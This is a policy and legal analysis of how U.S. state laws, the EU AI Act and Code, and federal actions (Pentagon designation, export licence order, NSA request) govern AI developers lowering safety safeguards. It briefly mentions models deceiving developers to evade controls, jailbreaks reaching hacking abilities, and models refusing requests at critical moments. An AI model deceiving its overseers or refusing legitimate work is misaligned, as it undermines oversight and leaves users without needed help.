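| Who can sue over a broken framework | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Emergency exception | None | None | None |

Under all three laws, a developer that breaks its framework for a good reason has still broken the law. But the attorney general may decide not to sue, or may ask for a small penalty. That official judges the breach afterwards, roughly as the public does in Gross's model of extra-legal measures.

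The developer still writes the framework. If the framework includes an escape clause and the developer follows its terms, the developer complies with the framework even while a safeguard is off. None of the laws requires the framework to achieve a minimum level of safety. A court would therefore ask whether the developer followed its own rules, much as the judges in *Youngstown* asked whether Truman had followed the law, except that the developer can change its rules itself.

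SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The operative parts of the New York and Illinois laws contain no such exception. All three laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, which could matter in disputes like the litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

That definition limits which marginal-risk arguments earn a developer an exemption. It leaves out the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore claim the exemption if its model's answer is in any library, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. It could still write the comparison with the rival into its framework.

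A developer does not have to report a lowered safeguard as an incident. The reportable incidents are:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

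Under that list, Anthropic apparently would not have had to report that its biological-weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, unless the lapse led to one of these harms. If any incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Earlier versions of California's law were stronger. Late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law firm Steptoe writes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that earlier proposals would also have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some AI. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so the publicity of a lawsuit might deter it more than the fine.

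The Illinois law goes further on audits than the other two laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls this the main difference and says the governor signed the law on July 6, 2026. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must describe and explain any material deviation from the law's requirements, including a breach of the framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

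An Illinois auditor is therefore the only outsider these three laws require to examine why a developer broke its rules. But the audit happens once a year, so, like Cole's late court rulings, it may influence the next emergency more than the present one.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act binds developers that sell in Europe. They can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Signing the code is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show compliance by other means.

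Each time a developer that signs changes its framework, it must record how and why. It must send the unredacted new version to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days of confirming it. The framework must also describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the developer's decisions to proceed with a model.

Signatories to the Code must review their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think that their adherence has been or will be materially undermined, for example because a safeguard is likely to become much less effective. The review must list every departure from the framework since the last one, with the reasons. A deliberate suspension would probably trigger an early review, though the Code sets no fixed deadline for finishing it.

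The Code's rules on frameworks contain no emergency exception. They also go further than the state laws by requiring a developer to judge a model's risk acceptable before putting it on the market. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess the risk again. The AI Office can therefore question whether a lower safeguard is good enough, as well as whether the company followed its own procedure. This review is closer to what the judges did in the Belmarsh case, although the AI Office would be reviewing a level of risk instead of a claimed emergency.

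Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to a model or order its recall. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Members of the public cannot enforce a developer's duties under the Act, but companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission.

Developers must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

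The AI Office may not have enough staff to use all this. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They worried that its employees were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow developments at the frontier. They also wanted the Commission to be able to change the Code with immediate effect in "very rare and exceptional cases", which suggests they thought regulators needed an emergency procedure too.

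### Employees and invited reviewers

A developer's own employees will usually learn of a suspension first. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe the company is breaking the law or posing a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

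An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without waiting for the attorney general. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Whistleblower protection has some large gaps. The California State Assembly's analysis notes that legislators removed contractors from California's protections, although contractors were the people using the platforms on which Anthropic's filters failed. Other employees can rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois adopted protections similar to California's, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York left them out of its final text. The EU Code's drafters thought European protection was inadequate and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated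 reporting channel.

A quick amendment also makes it harder for an employee to speak up. If the amended framework permits the suspension, the employee may have no broken rule to report. They would then have to show a specific and substantial danger, which is hard because even developers often cannot tell whether a model is dangerous.

Companies also invite outsiders to review their work, which can be useful. METR, for example, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report and publicly called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an important threshold. Anthropic aims to have independent parties review its Risk Reports. For the industry as a whole, it goes further and recommends that third parties decide whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek outside experts' views on a model's risks and safeguards.

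Invited reviewers can be expert and frank, but the company generally decides what they see and when. A developer that suspended a safeguard in a hurry might not call them in until the claimed emergency was over.

### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Legislators could create a stronger check by placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories and letting the government block risky training. None of the three state laws includes either measure.

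Evaluators inside a laboratory would answer much of Posner and Vermeule's objection, because they could see the test results and watch staff make the decision. A power to block training would also let the government act before a model is trained, which matters because the model would remain after the emergency ends. To let the government restore a filter on a model already in use, the law would also need to cover safeguards after release.

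Such a law might favour large companies, which can afford inspections more easily than small ones and may welcome a rule that also slows their rivals. That is a reason to examine who would write and apply the rules, but inspection could still work.

American nuclear regulation offers a precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every operating power plant and reassigns them after some years so that they do not grow too close to the operator. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions if it must act immediately to protect the public and there is no apparent way to protect people as well within those conditions. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure, and the plant must notify the Commission as soon as practical, and within an hour at most.

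This exception addresses both questions raised in Belmarsh by requiring an immediate danger and a measure that the danger calls for. A plant could not use it on the grounds that a competitor had weaker safeguards. It would be harder to apply to AI, where engineers understand the hazards less well and there is no agreed standard set of safety conditions, but the one-hour notice would be easy to copy.

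### A safeguard lowered overnight

Suppose that in March 2028, when all three state laws apply in full, a large developer turns off the biological-weapons filters for its business customers at midnight. It says that a rival has released a similar model without filters. At nine the next morning, its board approves a new framework that permits the change. The developer has signed the EU Code. Outsiders would learn of this at very different times:

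- **The first night:** The engineers who run the filters know, and so may some safety staff, who could alert the attorney general in California or Illinois. Customers might notice that the model now answers questions it used to refuse.
- **After about a week:** The AI Office should have the new framework and the reasons for the change. The five business days run from the moment the company confirms the update, and the company's own framework describes how it decides that.
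- **After up to 30 days:** The public can read the new text and the justification, if the change is a "material modification". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define this term.
- **After a year or more:** An Illinois auditor reports on the episode, and the company publishes a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report.

Some companies, such as Anthropic, have promised to publish changes faster than the state laws require.

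For nine hours, the developer broke the framework then in force. An attorney general could seek a penalty for that, though probably a small one. If the board had met before midnight, there would have been no breach. The attorney general could not easily challenge the new framework, because the state laws only require the developer to give a justification, however weak.

However, all three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If executives had cited the rival's model knowing it had strong filters, the attorney general could sue over the lie. The company may redact its justification to protect trade secrets or national security, but it must keep the full version for five years, far less than the roughly four decades Korematsu's lawyers had to wait for the full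 version of the government's justification.

The AI Office could do the most. It could demand the evidence, decide that the remaining risk was unacceptable, and ultimately order the model off the European market. But it would probably need weeks to decide, and it could not stop the company from serving customers outside Europe. Members of the public could not sue under any of the state laws. Someone injured partly because of the model's answers could try suing for ordinary negligence, but only after the injury.

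Suppose the developer turned the filters back on after 14 days and restored the old framework. By then, the AI Office would have known about the suspension for about a week. In the United States, the 30-day rule, which is reasonable for routine revisions, would have let the company wait until the suspension was over before telling the public. The company might also argue that such a brief change was never material.

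New York could close part of this gap without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets the state office that administers it consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could require developers to report within 72 hours whenever they deliberately lower a safeguard, which is the deadline that already applies to incidents. The report would have to state what emergency the developer claims and why the change is needed. The Act does not appear to let the office order the safeguard restored, but officials would know about the suspension while it was still in effect.

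## When can a government override a developer's decisions about safety?

State regulators and auditors can question a developer's decision to lower a safeguard. A national government can also try to make safety decisions itself. In 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions on how the military could use its models. The US Commerce Department later issued an order that led the company to shut down two models for everyone. Officials cited national security both times.

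### The Pentagon's demand

American military and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could kill without human control. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the lawsuits that followed, recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

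The two bans came from Anthropic's usage policy, the rules its customers accept, not from its RSP. Anthropic could enforce them only through its contract, because it could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a use it disliked. But a government could put the same kinds of pressure on a developer to drop a safeguard in its safety framework.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and certain kinds of surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier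 if it could not accept these terms.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that elected leaders should decide how the military fights, and that Anthropic was trying to seize "veto power" over its operations. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, but a commander under attack would hardly have time to wait for an answer.

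Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying in February that the department had no interest in either use. If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide. A government can reasonably insist on making that decision, but the statement suggests that the bans would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice.

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to serve the Pentagon without restrictions. Also on February 24, probably by coincidence, Anthropic announced the long-planned version of its RSP that dropped the pledge to pause.

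Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He signed the formal papers on March 3. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

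### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other orders. He can also direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. Deliberate refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The president does not need to declare an emergency first, and the Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.

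President Trump used the Defense Production Act in 2020 to make General Motors accept a contract for ventilators. In 2023 President Biden required AI developers to report on training very large models, using a separate power in the Act to gather information from industry. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The Act has limits. It does not let the president force individuals to work for an employer, and its original power to seize property lapsed in 1953. How far it could reach into a developer's safety decisions depends on what the government orders:

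- **Serving the Pentagon first.** This is what the Act is for. If Anthropic had too little computing power for all its customers, the president could probably put the military at the front of the queue.
- **Supplying the same model without the two bans.** Lawyers disagree about this. The government could argue that it may compel a company to accept a contract, and that deleting two clauses leaves the product unchanged. Anthropic could answer that federal regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale". The government might then say that a limit on use is not a term of sale, or rewrite the regulations.
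- **Retraining the model so that it stops refusing.** This would be the hardest order to defend. A supplier may generally reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could say that the retrained model would be a new product. It could also argue that the order compelled speech, because training shapes what a model says. Courts have not settled that question.

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, so no court ruled on these questions. His threat later weakened his case, because he had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a danger.

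The Act also protects companies from damages and penalties for complying with an order. A developer that lowered a safeguard on the president's orders might therefore escape California's fines for breaking its own framework, and people harmed by the change might be unable to recover damages from it. Congress wrote that protection for manufacturers that had to delay deliveries to other customers, but the wording is much broader.

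### Two designations in two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | Law of 2010 on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
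| Early decision | Judge Lin blocked the designation on March 26 | Three judges refused on April 8 to suspend it |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25) |

In March, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. It also blocked Trump's instruction to the federal agencies. Fortune's *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon’s ‘Orwellian notion’* (2026) quotes her as saying that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". To her, the measures looked like punishment for disagreeing with the government.

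Two weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), three judges declined to suspend the other designation while they considered the case, without deciding whether it was lawful. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, Anthropic, against the risk that, if they suspended it, judges would be managing how the Pentagon obtained vital technology "during an active military conflict". They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some losses it could never recover, and agreed to hear the case quickly.

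The judges had some reason to think Anthropic's losses were limited. Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the vast majority of customers, and Claude had become the app store's second most popular app after the dispute. But the judges also treated the company's free-speech claim as mainly financial, because Anthropic had not shown that it had stopped speaking out. On that reasoning, a company that keeps criticising the government finds it harder to get early protection from retaliation.

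Judge Lin's August ruling was much harsher about the government's evidence. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

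The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic. The memo based this largely on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The record also did not show which milder measures Hegseth had considered, although the 2010 law allowed a designation only if no milder measure was reasonably available. She added that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating with the company or discussed working with it on its Mythos model.

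Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that Michael said on September 3 that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". He was right about the designation under the 2018 law, because Judge Lin had no power to review that designation.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, the main issue was whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 law refers to someone who may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" its use. The majority used dictionary definitions, under which "manipulate" can mean to control skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow. On that reading, the designation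 depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law against hostile actors who work by deception, and that it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), the legal commentator Kevin Frazier also argues that Congress's own statements about the law are evidence against the majority's reading.

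Henderson's objection matters for every developer with a safety framework. If the Pentagon can designate a company a supply-chain risk over an openly stated restriction, it could do the same over a promise to keep certain filters on, if it found that promise unreasonable. But the exclusion applies only to federal procurement, so it would have little effect on a developer that does not sell to the government.

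### How far the judges deferred

Judge Lin agreed that courts owe the government deference on national security, but cited a Supreme Court ruling that deference does not justify "abdication of the judicial role". She tested the measures against the danger the government claimed, much as the judges in Belmarsh did. Even if Anthropic might secretly tamper with a military model, that risk could not explain a ban at agencies with no role in national security, or an order that contractors stop buying Claude for their civilian business. The government's lawyers had already retreated from that order. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal summary, records their assurance that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

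The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower measure, Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and the majority said that such assessments called for "more deference". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly during important operations.

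These rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the judges considered different risks. Judge Lin found no sign that Anthropic could sabotage Claude from outside. Katsas worried that a model trained to refuse certain requests might refuse at the wrong moment without anyone at Anthropic intervening. That is a real possibility, but it applies to every supplier that trains its models to refuse requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That opacity is a better reason to test every company's models than to exclude Anthropic's.

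The courts disagree about retaliation and urgency. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected the claim of retaliation. The 2018 law normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond, but an agency may act first if it finds an urgent national security interest. Hegseth used this exception, so he both declared the emergency and gained the power that came with it. Judge Lin considered the same events under the other law and found that the government had shown no urgency that justified skipping a hearing.

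The best evidence against the claim of urgency is that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction early, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could fairly reply that it could not replace the software overnight during a war. But if it could safely use Claude until September, it could probably have given Anthropic a few weeks to answer the charges before deciding.

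There is still dispute over how much weight judges should give to a doubtful security claim. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a travel ban on security grounds despite the president's hostile remarks about Muslims. A year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, it rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues that courts should reconcile the two cases by deferring when officials have used their expertise, but not when the stated reason is a pretext. Judge Lin took a similar approach. The drawback of this test is that judges have to work out officials' motives, though social media posts that reveal those motives make this easier.

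The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, sides with the Pentagon. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it agrees that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But it says Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

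### What the Pentagon achieved

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by mid-November. Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that it will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal against Judge Lin's August decision too.

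Neither court said the Pentagon could force Anthropic to lift its two bans, and Anthropic never lifted them. The government failed to override the company in that sense, but it did not need Anthropic's consent to get what it wanted. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. By June, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon had finished about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google.

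OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater", so it is unclear how much the Pentagon gave up by switching. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. A government that can choose among several developers can get around a restriction that only one of them insists on. This would be much harder if they all kept the same restriction, or if Congress made it law.

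### The order that stopped two models

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out any mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

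The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company reportedly had about 90 minutes' notice. It could not separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways around the safeguards that stop a model from answering dangerous requests. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says researchers had reportedly found a way to reach the models' unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and also found in other companies' models.

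Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that, in the administration's view, Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had not responded seriously. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had reasons to want the models to be both safe and available. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

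Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's lawyers call several parts of the licence requirement novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology. It had also never used a rule about certain countries' intelligence services to require a licence for foreigners of every nationality. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over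 remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. But the lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern.

On June 26, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but did not explain what this involved. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction for a few more days. The general shutdown lasted 18 days. Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

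### The order as an emergency measure

Constitutional lawyers would ask whether the government declared an emergency measure openly, gave reasons for it, set a time limit and allowed someone else to review it.

**Declaration.** Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to makers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment about sales to China, and does not publish them. The public learned of this one from Anthropic. If the company could have complied without shutting the models down, it might have kept quiet, and few people would have known that the government had intervened.

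The government did not publish its evidence. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked what tests the government had run, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the restriction lifted. A published order would have answered these questions. The one about other models is probably the most important. If rivals' models had the same weakness, stopping only Anthropic's would have done little for security, and people would reasonably wonder whether the Pentagon dispute had influenced the decision.

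The shutdown had no time limit. It ended because Anthropic and the government reached an understanding, and it could have lasted longer if Anthropic had refused for a long time or Lutnick had changed his mind. Anthropic also had much more to lose from delay than the government did, which is a poor basis for negotiating lasting rules about future releases.

Kessler testified that no interagency review took place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. The four members of Congress pointed to a section of the 2018 Act that calls for interagency consultation and public notice before the Commerce Department identifies an emerging technology. Commerce seems to have avoided that procedure by relying on its interim powers.

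Courts could not do much either. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies, so a company would have to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had no such power. But judges would have had to act very quickly to help anyone within 18 days.

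By these tests, the order was a badly designed emergency measure, but stopping the models may still have been right. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done something similar. Anthropic also says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

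The government could also have chosen a less drastic measure, such as limiting the licence requirement to the countries it was worried about, or giving Anthropic a few days to start checking users' nationality or to block the jailbreak. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the flaw was, so they cannot tell whether a few days' delay would have been too dangerous. The shutdown also harmed security, because organisations in the United States and allied countries were using the models to find and repair flaws in their own software.

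The effects reached beyond Anthropic. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, then waited until July for approval of a general release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure, which suggests that the procedure was not very voluntary. In August the administration completed its framework for the procedure but did not publish it.

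### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their research on cryptography. The agency wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises the report. Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

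According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), at least three developers had been telling the government since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The developers had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies agreed to pause. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but said these posed no immediate threat.

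This intervention was probably the best justified of the three. It concerned a single line of research, the danger was specific, and nobody can take back a code-breaking method once it has leaked. Officials also had a good reason for some secrecy, because other governments would have known where to look if officials had announced which problem the models were close to solving.

However, the request had no published legal basis or end date, and no outside body is known to have reviewed it. Such a request may need as many controls as an order. Companies are free to refuse a request, but these companies had watched the government shut down Anthropic's models in June and might not have felt free to refuse. A company that agrees also has no order to challenge in court. While the matter stayed secret, banks, hospitals and other users of the weaker encryption had less reason to replace it quickly.

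VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", but considers the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. If the report is right, developers' published frameworks do not fully describe who decides whether a model is released. Secret reviewers may well be stricter than the companies, but outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers apply the same standard to every company or ever ask for fewer safeguards.

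### Economic sanctions and the European rules

An American president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to override a developer's decisions. After declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad, the president may block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents invoke this Act in most of the long-running emergencies they renew each year. A president might use it to stop a developer from serving foreign customers, but it would not cover a model that only Americans used.

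In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Act does not authorise tariffs, although it lets the president "regulate" imports. The Court based its ruling on the Act's wording and did not decide whether Trump's declared emergencies were real. The president can still block transactions under the Act, but the decision suggests that using it in a new way against AI developers would require clear support in its text.

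The Act also exempts the exchange of information and "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption to block Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too, though a court might see working attack code differently. The Act has one advantage over an is-informed letter, which is that the president has to declare the emergency publicly and renew it every year.

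The European Union's AI Act contains a much more careful exception. High-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in policing or critical infrastructure, normally have to pass an assessment before anyone may sell or use them. Article 46 lets a national authority permit the sale or use of a particular system before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission is temporary, and the assessment must continue without undue delay. The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

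In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities may start using a system before they have permission, as long as they request it during or soon after use. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. The risk of losing that output gives officials a reason not to claim an emergency lightly.

Article 46 therefore provides for reasons, a time limit and review by another body. But it applies to the assessment of high-risk systems, not to the separate duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, so a government could not use it to excuse Anthropic or OpenAI from the safety rules on their most capable models. The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European defence ministry made the same demand as the Pentagon, only national law and the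 supplier's contract would limit it.

### Proposals for limiting these powers

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict an AI model. The government would have to disclose each use of this power, the developer could go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule the president. These limits would apply whatever law the president relied on, so he could not avoid them by using export controls instead. The think tank mentions two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

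Its main argument is that an administration could abuse the present arrangement by secretly naming its own party a "trusted partner" with early access to a powerful model before an election, and leaving out the opposition. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public could not easily find out if it did, because the government does not have to publish its list of trusted partners.

Mayer Brown describes a more modest step that needs no new statute. Once the government has identified which abilities concern it, the Commerce Department could publish a technical threshold for all developers under its existing rules. This would address a complaint from Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, that the administration makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation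 "equates to more national security". He has a point about speed, since officials cannot write a general rule as soon as they discover a danger. But they could write one within a few months and use a private letter only until then.

American surveillance law lets officials act quickly and still answer to a judge. In an emergency, the attorney general may authorise a wiretap on a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply for one within seven days. The court meets in secret, so the government can show it classified evidence. If the court refuses the order, the government generally cannot use what it collected. Congress could give the same court, or a similar one with technical advisers, the power to review orders that stop an AI model.

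If such an order expired after 14 days unless a judge extended it, Lutnick's order of June 12 would have run out on June 26, the day he sent his second letter. To extend it, he would have had to show a judge why Fable 5 should stay restricted and whether other companies' models had the same flaw. Anthropic could have negotiated knowing the shutdown would end soon unless the government had a good case.

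As with a company's own decisions, the rules should probably be stricter when a government wants a safeguard removed than when it wants a model stopped, because removing a safeguard by mistake is harder to undo. A law could let officials stop a model first and justify it afterwards, but require a judge's approval before they compel a developer to lower a safeguard. The exception to stopping first would be a model that people urgently need for defence, because stopping it could also do lasting harm.

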